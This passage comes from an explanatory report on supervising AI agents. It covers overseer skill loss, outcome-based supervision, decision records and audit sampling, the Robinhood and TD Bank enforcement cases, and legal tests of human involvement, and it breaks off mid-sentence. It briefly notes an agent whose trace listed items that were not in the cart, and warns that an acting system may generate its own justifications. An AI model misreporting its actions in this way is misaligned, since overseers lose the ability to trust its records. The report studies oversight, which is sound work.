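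Other experiments measure learning or short-term effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant, which was then removed without warning. This group did worse on the last three problems and gave up more readily. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI were not significantly faster and scored 17% lower on a later test.

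But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also reports a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when it was taken away. The way people use AI therefore seems to matter a good deal, but participants chose how to use it, and the keener learners may have been the ones who asked for explanations.

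In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users of coding agents said that losing their understanding of the code was one of their main concerns. In a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. These self-reports help show what the work feels like, but they don't measure skill. Self-assessment can be misleading, as it was for the people who missed silent defects while feeling very confident.

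Mitchell and colleagues therefore lack the evidence to state as a general fact that oversight weakens the overseer's skills. None of these studies measured people's skills before and after months of supervising agents. In the coding experiment, people got better at supervising within a single session after seeing their results. The claim is still plausible enough that an organisation would be unwise to wait for proof, particularly with new staff, who may never acquire the skill.

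### Judging an agent by its results

One objection is that a supervisor may not need to know how an agent gets its results if the results are good. A hospital manager can't judge a surgeon's technique but can see how many patients develop infections, and people hire electricians without knowing how to wire a house.

A supervisor who only partly understands an agent can do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, an early language model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Judged by scores alone, trusting the model would have worked better in that trial than having doctors use their judgement about its advice.

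Supervision by results works well when the results arrive soon and everyone can see them. Suppose the retailer has another agent choose couriers for replacement lamps. Within a week or so, the retailer knows which parcels arrived late or broken. If too many did, it can change the instructions or go back to the old method without anyone reading a trace. Much software work can be supervised the same way, as long as the tests cover what matters.

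It works badly when outcomes take a long time. If an agent decides 200 loan applications a day and a bad loan takes a year to show, the bank will have made

200 × 365 = 73,000

decisions before it learns how the early ones turned out. Medicine often faces this delay. A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, which Sánchez also reviews, randomised nearly 106,000 women. Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, but that alone could not show how many cancers the screening had missed. The researchers had to wait for cancers that came to light between screenings, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the AI group did no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its results are encouraging, and they took a large randomised trial that few deployers could run for themselves.

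People who use a model at work can miss how poorly it performs overall. Hospitals were already using a computer model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested it on patients' records. The model scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Staff could notice that a particular warning was wrong, but they couldn't tell from individual cases how the model did across all patients.

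The comparison with human experts also fails when every case shares the same error. Suppose the retailer changes its refund policy, and each of 100 clerks independently has a 1% chance of misreading the change. On average one clerk misreads it, and a manager can spot that clerk by comparing refusal rates. If one agent with the same 1% chance handles every case, the expected number of errors is the same, but there is a 99% chance that nothing goes wrong and a 1% chance that every affected case does. Comparing decisions would not reveal the error then, because all of them would share it. However, a single correction to the agent's instructions may fix the problem everywhere.

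Managers do not judge human experts by results alone. Surgeons have passed examinations, and their colleagues watch them work and can object. A deployer has to arrange something equivalent for an agent, especially where outcomes stay hidden, as when a retailer pays a false refund claim and the customer keeps quiet. The retailer could have an experienced clerk decide a random sample of settled refunds again, without seeing the agent's answers, and then compare the two sets of decisions. This would give it results by which to judge the agent, but only if it still employs someone who can decide refunds well without the agent.

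## Records, audits and gaps that surface late

A clerk who makes a fresh decision on a settled refund needs the material the agent had at the time. The retailer may no longer have that material, even if its software logged every step the agent took.

A log records what a system did, such as which tools it called, when, and whether each call worked. Engineers use it mainly to find faults. A decision record is evidence that lets an outsider, such as an auditor, regulator or judge, establish what the organisation decided, on what grounds, under whose authority, and whether the decision was right. These outsiders can't rely on what staff remember. A log is usually part of a decision record, but it is rarely enough by itself.

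### One refused lamp

Suppose the retailer's agent refuses an £85 refund for a cracked lamp on 3 March. In September the customer takes the dispute to an ombudsman, who asks why the retailer refused the claim and who could have changed the decision. The log lists everything the agent did, in order and to the second.

| What the ombudsman needs | What the log contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
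| The inputs as they stood | Links to the photograph and the courier's record | The March version of the courier's record, which the courier has since corrected |
| The policy version | "Retrieved damage policy" | The March wording, which the retailer replaced in June |
| The model version | "refund-model-latest" | Which model had that name on 3 March |
| The tools called | Every call, with its time | Nothing |
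| The agent's output | "Refused: damage not consistent with transit" | Nothing |
| The authority for the decision | An account called "refund-agent" | Who allowed the agent to refuse such claims, and who could overrule it |
| Any human act | "Case viewed, 16:20" | Who viewed it, and why they left the refusal in place |
| The outcome | "Email sent, case closed" | What happened to the customer's reply |

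The ombudsman can tell from the log that the agent opened the photograph and refused the claim seven seconds later. But the log doesn't show whether the courier's record in March described an undamaged parcel, which would make the refusal reasonable, or already mentioned a crushed box, which would mean the agent ignored good evidence.

More technical detail would not answer the ombudsman's other question. Under the retailer's staff rules, a shift supervisor could overrule any refusal within 30 days, but nobody had linked that rule to the case or told the customer about it.

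An investigator can reproduce a rule-based system's decision by running the old code on the old inputs, but this doesn't work reliably for agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) explains that an agent generates its course of action while it runs, so a second run may take different steps. The developer may also have withdrawn the model. A competent person usually has to decide the case again from the same material and compare the answers, so the retailer has to keep that material.

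The ordinary software around the model should write the record, because the model's account may be wrong. In the pizza order described earlier, the agent's trace listed three items when the cart contained two. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that the system that acted may also generate the explanation and the checks that justify its action. The record should still include the agent's stated reason, but as part of the agent's output, since it may not be the real cause of the decision.

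### Why gaps stay hidden

A fault in an agent's record-keeping has no visible effect until somebody asks about an old case, because the agent can settle the next 10,000 requests without a usable record of the last 10,000. A missing policy version can therefore go unnoticed, whereas a missing delivery address causes trouble the same day because the parcel can't leave.

Managers are unlikely to find the fault on a dashboard, because a dashboard counts only what the software recorded. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 requests a day and times out on 60 of them, and the surrounding software sends those customers a standard refusal without creating a case. The dashboard shows 9,940 requests, all with outcomes, so the missing 60 look like a slight drop in demand.

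An auditor who asks for a list of cases to sample will get one from the same database, so the 60 missing refusals can't come up in the sample. The audit may correctly find that every sampled case had a complete record.

Comparing the case database with a count from another system would reveal missing records. If the retailer's website received 10,000 requests and the database has 9,940, someone should look for the other 60. The retailer's bank statement already provides a second count of payments, but refusals don't appear on it because no money moves, so missing refusals are easier to overlook.

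Gaps also get harder to repair over time. On 4 March, the retailer could have found the policy wording, the model version and the supervisor's name within an hour. By September, the retailer has changed the policy and the model, the courier has changed its record, and the supervisor may have left. Even where a law requires the retailer to keep logs, the logs are of little use if they are full of links to things that have since changed.

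The retailer can test for this before an ombudsman does. Every few months, a manager could pick a case settled six months earlier and ask someone outside the refund office to reconstruct it from the records alone.

### How many cases to check

Good records make it possible to look for silent errors by sampling. If a share *q* of the settled cases is wrong and a clerk checks *n* of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one wrong case is

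1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

At the retailer's error rate of 1%, checking 100 cases gives a 63% chance. Reaching 95% takes 299 cases, because

1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.9505

and 298 cases fall just short. At three minutes a case, 299 cases take about 15 hours, or two days' work for one clerk. The number depends on the error rate and hardly at all on how many cases the agent settles, so a retailer with ten times as many refunds would need the same sample.

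The clerk has to draw the cases from the 9,500 the agent settled, since silent errors are never among the exceptions. A clerk who checked all 500 exceptions every day for a year would review 182,500 cases and find no silent errors. Auditing the exceptions instead is an easy mistake to make, because they conveniently have files, notes and a person's name attached already.

Finding one error shows only that errors exist. A sample of 299 would contain about three errors on average, but a sample with three errors is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For the retailer, that is roughly 20 to 275 wrong decisions a day. A manager who wants to know whether the agent is getting worse needs a much larger sample or the combined results of several months.

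The calculation also assumes that the clerk recognises every error. If the clerk recognises only three in four, the sample has to grow to 398. The seeded errors described earlier can show what share the clerk recognises.

A random sample can easily miss an error that affects a small group. Suppose 20 of the settled requests each day come from customers on islands that use a local courier, and the agent wrongly refuses half of them because it can't read that courier's records. Ten errors among 9,500 decisions is a rate of about 0.1%, and a sample of 299 would have only a 27% chance of including one. If the clerk instead checks five random island cases, the chance is

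1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

Sampling small groups separately is therefore very efficient if somebody has an idea which groups to check. It makes sense to start with the customers whose cases differ most from those the retailer used to test the agent.

### Robinhood's approval bots

In 2021 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, fined the app-based broker Robinhood Financial $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. Part of the case concerned options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. Options can be risky, and a broker must use due diligence before approving a customer to trade them.

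Robinhood left most approvals of options accounts to algorithms it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by the firm's principals, the senior staff responsible for supervision. The bots often approved customers based on inconsistent or illogical information. Thousands of the approved customers failed Robinhood's own criteria or had red flags in their accounts.

So Robinhood apparently had much of the information it needed to see that these approvals were doubtful, but it lacked an adequate check on applications the bots had approved. As with wrongly paid refunds, complaints were unlikely to reveal these mistakes.

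The failure began when Robinhood launched options trading in December 2017, and FINRA described it as continuing in 2021. FINRA, an outside regulator, established the failure through an investigation more than three years after it began. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the findings.

FINRA didn't say how many customers the bots approved in total, so the error rate is unknown. If it was close to 1%, a clerk who compared 299 approved applications with the firm's criteria would probably have found one that should have been rejected in the first weeks.

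According to the same settlement, Robinhood failed to report tens of thousands of written customer complaints to FINRA from January 2018 to December 2020, mainly because a company policy exempted broad categories of complaint that FINRA's rules covered. Anyone who judged Robinhood by its reported complaints would have thought far too well of it, and an auditor who sampled only those complaints could have found every one in order.

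The size of the penalty is a poor measure of how much harm the bots did, because the fine also covered misleading information and system outages. Customers harmed by those two problems were due at least $12 million of the $12.6 million in restitution.

### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

American banks must look for signs of money laundering and report suspicious transactions. In a large bank, software compares transactions with rules, which bankers call scenarios, and creates an alert when something matches. Analysts then review the alerts. The software is much simpler than an AI agent, but as in the refund office, people see only what the software passes to them.

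In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, and its American parent company pleaded guilty to charges over failures in this system. They agreed to pay $1.8 billion in penalties, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true, TD's software did not monitor domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that carries wages and bill payments, from about 2011. It also left out most cheques, transfers between accounts at TD, and many other types of transaction. Between January 2018 and 12 April 2024, more than 14.6 billion transactions, worth over $18.3 trillion, went through without automated monitoring. These were 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value.

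By these figures, the monitored transactions averaged about $5,000 and the unmonitored ones about $1,250. Concentrating on larger payments isn't obviously foolish, and the Department of Justice accepts that the unmonitored transactions were a mix of lower and higher risk. But TD never systematically reviewed whether its exclusions still made sense, even though some dated from 2008.

The bank's own staff found the gap first. In 2012 they raised the risk rating of domestic ACH transfers, largely because nobody was monitoring them, and proposed rules for monitoring them. An executive rejected the proposal. Another employee raised the lack of ACH and cheque monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020, without success. The anti-money-laundering department worked under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year.

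Audits caught fewer of TD's problems than one might expect. In 2018 TD's internal auditors found that some rules used an outdated list of high-risk countries, and in 2020 that the bank had no proper procedure for adding rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had raised the second problem in 2013. Both findings concerned the rules for transactions that the software already monitored. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, concluded in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that the bank's independent testing had failed to identify material gaps. The OCC (2024) also found the testing deficient. TD neither admitted nor denied the regulators' findings, apart from the facts it had accepted in its guilty plea.

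According to FinCEN, managers at TD who knew about the gaps mostly didn't pass the information up, and they didn't tell the bank's regulators, who could have forced a change, how large the gaps were. Some people inside the bank had known about them for over a decade. Outsiders uncovered some of the crimes. In April 2022, law enforcement alerted TD to one group of shell companies, and the bank filed its first report on them. By then, the companies had moved nearly $120 million through TD.

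Some of TD's monitoring had no practical effect. In 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, and in August 2020 it added Zelle payments to two existing rules. The rules flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in any 30 days, so the rules covered activity that the Department of Justice said "effectively could not occur". An audit that checked only whether the rules existed could have missed the problem. In July 2021, executives told the OCC that the bank was using these rules to monitor Zelle.

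TD also largely abandoned a method for finding silent errors. Banks can examine transactions that fall just below a rule's threshold and lower the threshold if too many are suspicious. A senior TD executive described this practice to an oversight committee after another American bank got into trouble partly for dropping it. TD itself had effectively stopped by the beginning of 2018, and over the next five years it tested only one of about 40 rules this way. Even regular testing would have missed the main gap, however, because it can't examine transactions that never enter the system.

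Putting every transaction through the software would not have been enough for TD, because with the same staff and rules it would have made the review queue longer. FinCEN found that in 2018 the bank already had over 70,000 alerts waiting for review from the small share of transactions it did monitor. Random sampling would also have taken a lot of staff time, because laundering is much rarer than refund errors. If one transaction in 25,000 were criminal, an analyst would have to check about 75,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and might not recognise it.

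Comparing a list of every type of transaction the bank handled with a list of the types the software read would have exposed the gap, without anyone having to find a criminal first. FinCEN reports that the software lacked the codes needed to monitor 98% of domestic ACH transfers, the sort of omission such a comparison reveals in an afternoon.

### What agents record

Deployers can probably get a good log from most current agents, but it is less clear how often they can get a decision record. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents and noted which safeguards each described clearly. Forty clearly described the agent's access to tools, and 37 clearly described its traces. Only six made clear where a person or a policy could stop the agent, and four made clear whether the check on the result was independent of the agent. Two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action,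 and one clearly described how an affected person could challenge it.

This is rather indirect evidence about products. Of the 63 documents, 46 were research papers, whose authors had little reason to describe a complaints procedure. Shi and DiFranzo also chose technically detailed documents, and stress that a company may have controls it doesn't publish. A retailer's complaints procedure would normally be in its customer terms, not the agent's technical manual. Still, a deployer who buys an agent and reads its documentation will apparently learn much more about what the agent can do and log than about how to correct it.

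In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose a minimum set of records covering when the agent started, paused and stopped, what it did, what it decided or passed on, and what people did in response. They also want the system to save the agent's goals, permissions and governing policies at the start, which would fill several of the gaps in the lamp case. They haven't tested the proposal in a working business.

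Their sample log, from an agent that writes emails for a company, shows how difficult this is even for people who have thought about it. The log records the model's name, when it finished the email, the system's request for approval, and the reply, which was an instruction to change the date of an event to 31 October. It doesn't show why the date was wrong or what the person had looked at before replying. The approver was also the "initiator", the person who had started the task. That may be fine for an invitation, but for a refund it would let a clerk approve their own request, and an auditor would notice only if they knew what "initiator" meant.

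FINRA warned in December 2025 that complicated, multi-step reasoning by agents can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. It later asked brokerage firms how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. In its oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA wrote that the risks of agents that work with little human checking may be "compounded by limited auditability", according to Almazora (2026) in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. A quarter of the firms had told FINRA that they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

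FINRA suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no agent access to trading or payment systems. Almazora's account mentions no enforcement case over an AI agent. Activity logs would answer some of the ombudsman's questions about the lamp, but they wouldn't show who could have overruled the refusal. Blocking access to payment systems would also prevent an agent from paying refunds.

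### Privacy, cost and unread reports

A full decision record contains a lot of personal information. The retailer would keep photographs of people's homes, their addresses and whatever else they mentioned in their emails, and a thief who broke into the archive would get all of it. Records of what staff did, with times and reasons, can also be used to monitor them. Shi and DiFranzo cite research in which record-keeping for accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance.

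It is sometimes better to keep less. The retailer could delete a record once the customer can no longer challenge the decision, and keep records of refusals longer than records of payments, since the customers who come back are mostly those it refused. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different people different views of the same case, linked by one identifier. An engineer might need the full trace, while the customer needs to know what the retailer decided, who was responsible and how to object. The retailer could also keep a digital fingerprint of each document, which can prove that the courier's record has changed since March but can't show what it used to say.

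Storage itself is cheap for a refund office. If each request comes with 3 megabytes of photographs and text, a year's records take up

10,000 × 3 MB × 365 ≈ 11 terabytes

At an assumed 2p per gigabyte a month, storage costs about £220 a month. An agent that saves a screenshot of every step would need far more space. The larger expense is probably engineers' time, because they have to connect the case database to the old policies, the model versions and the staff rota, and keep those connections working when any of these sources changes.

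A more fundamental objection is that nobody reads the records, and TD Bank is an example of this too. In 2020 the executive responsible for its money-laundering controls in the United States regularly received reports on unusual cash activity. The February report highlighted two companies that had bought $8.5 million of official bank cheques, nearly all with cash. The companies belonged to a network that moved about $474 million through the bank. The executive later said that she hadn't read the reports carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them, but she was the only recipient. According to FinCEN, her only comment on the reports in this period was to ask for them less often.

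The same network also shows that a record can be on file and still omit the most important fact. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and name the person who carries them out. TD filed more than 500 such reports, covering over $400 million, that did not name the network's leader, Da Ying Sze, although he made the deposits himself in the bank's branches. An audit that checked only whether TD had filed the forms would have missed the omission.

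The objection holds for reports, which are useless if nobody reads them, like the Carer's Allowance alerts that no caseworker handled. It is weaker for decision records, most of which can stay unread forever as long as someone can find the right one when a customer objects or an auditor draws a sample. Anthropic could search the 481 million stored transcripts described earlier only because it had kept them before it knew what it would be looking for.

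## What the law counts as human involvement

Data protection rules in the EU, Britain and California give people extra rights when software alone makes important decisions about them. An organisation can avoid some of the resulting duties if it can show that one of its staff was really involved. A clerk's name on the decision record is not conclusive legal proof that a person took the decision.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), produced by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) with the law firm Shoosmiths, separates two legal roles for human review. Review before a decision can take it outside the special rules for "solely automated" decisions. The law can also require review, for instance when someone contests a decision that software made alone. A lender that lets refused applicants appeal to a person may be meeting that duty, but its original refusals are still automated.

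### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

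Under advisory guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision can still be "solely" automated even if an employee presses the final button. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in its binding SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored how likely a woman was to repay her debts, and a lender that received the score refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract.

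The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation under these rules, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A similar problem may arise when an organisation uses an agent. If the agent rates a case "high risk" and the clerk nearly always refuses high-risk cases, the rating may already be the decision. The judges did not specify how strong the reliance has to be. The case also concerned two separate companies, so the ruling's effect is less certain when one organisation both produces and uses the score.

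In its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, says it is a mistake to assume that a decision can't be automated if a person supervises the system. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the tool. The Supervisor recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This is only advice, and the Supervisor states in the paper that it offers no legal interpretation.

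A person affected by an automated decision can also ask how it was reached. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome may be enough, but handing over a complex formula isn't. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, it has to disclose them to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

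A deployer that only forwards an agent's own reasons may not meet this duty, because those reasons may not be what caused the decision. Resubmitting the case with one fact changed, as in the test with the blurred photograph, comes closer to what the Court described, but the deployer needs to still have the original model and inputs.

### Britain's "meaningful" involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced its Article 22 with new articles. Under these, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions.

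The new law is more permissive than the EU's. A British organisation can make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them, lets them give their views and contest the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data, remain more restricted.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces these rules, has drafted guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that explains what "meaningful" means. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says a reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence it, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data and factors behind the decision. The draft is advisory. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including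 profiling* (2026) says it will inform a statutory code, but *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report of 13 November, still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

In many cases, whether human involvement counts depends on when it happens. The person has to be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while it can still change. Of the three forms of oversight defined at the start, only a human in the loop can therefore make a decision non-automated under the draft. A supervisor who watches an agent pay refunds, or who examines them the following week, is involved too late. An engineer's work designing the system does not count either, because it happens long before any decision about a particular customer.

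The ICO also does not count occasional spot checks as human involvement in the decisions that nobody checks. Sampling 299 settled refunds for silent errors is useful to a retailer, but legally the other 9,201 decisions that day are as automated as before. The draft advises organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision, so the lamp log's entry "Case viewed, 16:20" would not be enough.

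Replacing fixed rules with an agent can bring a process under these provisions. In the ICO's example, a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its software applies that rule, so a person made the decision. When a lettings platform's software weighs someone's payment history and landlords' ratings to decide whether they may rent a property, the software makes the decision. The retailer's old refund system was much like the shop's card software, but an agent that judges whether a customer's story is believable is closer to the lettings platform.

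The provisions cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing an £85 refund for a lamp will usually fall short of that, while freezing a bank account or refusing credit online can meet it. But the ICO notes that the same decision can matter much more to some people than to others. It advises organisations that can't confidently tell who would be significantly affected to give everyone the safeguards. A retailer whose customers include people on very low incomes could reasonably follow this advice for larger refunds, even if it thinks the law doesn't require it.

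Formal authority to override an algorithm has little practical effect if managers discourage staff from using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

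The ICO found a similar difference between procedure and practice when it examined automated recruitment. Most employers said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at candidates' scores and chose whom to take forward. But *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's recruitment report, concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers concentrated on high scorers and were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low scorers.

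In one of the report's case studies, software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A successful candidate in the same hiring round may have had a proper human review, so an employer has to look at each group of candidates separately and can't describe the whole process as human or automated. The report doesn't give the number of employers that worked this way, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

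Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes earlier advice from the regulator on finding such cases. An organisation could flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Both conditions are necessary, because a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is careless.

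### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency has adopted binding regulations on what it calls automated decisionmaking technology. The rules cover software that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

A person's involvement counts only if they meet three conditions. They must know how to interpret the software's output and use it to make the decision. They must review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information. And they must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any condition isn't met, the business has to treat the decision as automated. It must then tell people beforehand, explain the decision if they ask, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a person.

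This is close to the British draft, but California put the conditions in the regulations, while British organisations have to rely on guidance for the detail. The Californian rules are narrower than SCHUFA in one respect. Earlier drafts would have covered software that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, for example by providing a score that was a key factor in it, but the agency dropped this wording. A Californian lender that uses a score heavily but has someone properly analyse the whole file is therefore outside the rules, while a European lender doing the same might still have to argue about whether it "draws strongly" on the score.

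The regulations cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare, but not ordinary shop refunds.

### Oversight and logs under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a high-risk system remains subject to the rules even when a person is in charge of the decision. The Act classifies systems largely by their purpose. For high-risk systems, human oversight is one of several binding duties, which the Act divides between the developer (the "provider") and the deployer.

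| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it (Article 14) | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) |
| Logs | Build in automatic recording of events (Article 12) and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19) | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
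| Operation | Supply instructions, including on how to oversee the system | Follow them, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk (Article 26) |

A company that builds an agent for its own use can have the duties of both developer and deployer. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the supplier of the underlying language model may be a third party with separate obligations. A bank that builds a lending agent on another company's model could therefore be the developer and deployer of the agent, but not the developer of the model.

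The log rules leave much out of a decision record. Article 12 focuses on events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not similarly require the log for a refused loan to name the person who could have overruled the agent.

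The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. These rules wouldn't cover the refund for the cracked lamp, but if the retailer had kept its log for exactly six months after the refusal on 3 March, the log would have been gone by 4 September. An ombudsman who wrote later that month would have found no log. Other laws may require longer retention.

These duties are settled law, but companies don't yet have to follow them. Most were due to apply from August 2026, and many guides still give that date, but the EU has since postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and the later one to AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as machinery.

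Many routine decisions will never fall under these rules. The table below gives the usual position, though a system's intended purpose can change it.

| Routine decision | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refunding a damaged lamp | No | Retail refunds aren't a listed use |
| Accepting a minor code change | Usually no | It may be if the code is itself a safety component |
| Shortlisting job applicants | Yes | Recruitment is listed |
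| Assessing whether someone can repay a loan | Yes | Creditworthiness is listed |
| Checking an account for financial fraud | Usually no | The credit category excludes fraud detection |
| Deciding who qualifies for a state benefit | Yes | Access to essential public benefits is listed |
| Pricing someone's health or life insurance | Yes | Risk assessment and pricing for both are listed |
| Paying a small claim for a stolen bicycle | Usually no | The insurance category covers only health and life |

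Nannini and colleagues reach the same view of customer-service agents that issue refunds. Transparency duties apply, so customers should be able to tell that they are dealing with AI, and the GDPR covers their personal data. The agent becomes high-risk only if the company uses it for a listed purpose, such as certain credit or insurance decisions. An agent that starts by issuing refunds and later offers customers a payment plan could therefore become high-risk even if the model stays the same.

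The Act is also hard to apply to agents. It does not define an agent, although most agents meet its definition of an AI system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries and a fairly stable risk when it enters use. But an agent can take different steps and use different tools each time. They consider the oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

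Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Closer monitoring by the deployer wouldn't solve this, because a person can't oversee a change that leaves no trace. In early 2026, the EU's AI Office had not yet published guidance specifically on agents, and the technical standard for logging and oversight was still a working draft.

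### What regulators advise about agents

Regulators have mostly responded to agents with advice and questions. The ICO opened a call for evidence on 8 October 2026 and closed it on 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, describes a 37-page document covering six themes, including accountability and automated decisions. The document is not binding, but the responses and the draft guidance will both feed into a statutory code that the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

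The ICO's questions show where it sees difficulty. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counted 30 requests for evidence. The ICO asked about tamper-evident logs that record which agent did what, summaries that tell people what an agent did with whose data, and how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages.

Decisions made in stages are probably the hardest problem for any test of human involvement. Suppose an agent chooses three documents to open, leaves out a fourth, summarises what it found and recommends refusing a loan. A clerk who studies the summary for ten minutes is involved in the last stage, but the omission of the fourth document may already have settled the outcome. The clerk can consider all the relevant data only if the record shows what the agent left out.

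Singapore published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before deploying it, and to decide in advance which steps need a person's approval, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also recommends checking whether human oversight remains effective over time, since approvers may come to trust the agent too much. This recommendation goes further than most legal tests, which describe what a reviewer must be able to do but don't require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

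In the United States, FINRA's suggestions on logging and shutting down agents are advisory too, but its existing supervision rule is binding. The rule requires each brokerage firm to have a system reasonably designed to keep its business within the law, whatever technology the firm uses.

American banking supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. Both versions are advisory, and the new one excludes generative and agentic AI. The 2011 guidance offered a useful standard for review, which it called "effective challenge", by people with the competence to find a model's faults, the incentives to look for them and enough influence to get changes made. A bank could still apply that standard to the people who supervise its AI agents, but it can't assume that following the new guidance covers their work.

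### Twenty seconds a file

Suppose a lender's agent assesses applications for personal loans and proposes an answer with a short reason. An experienced underwriter makes the final decision. She understands the agent's limits, can overturn any proposal and won't suffer for doing so. She has 20 seconds for each file, which comes to

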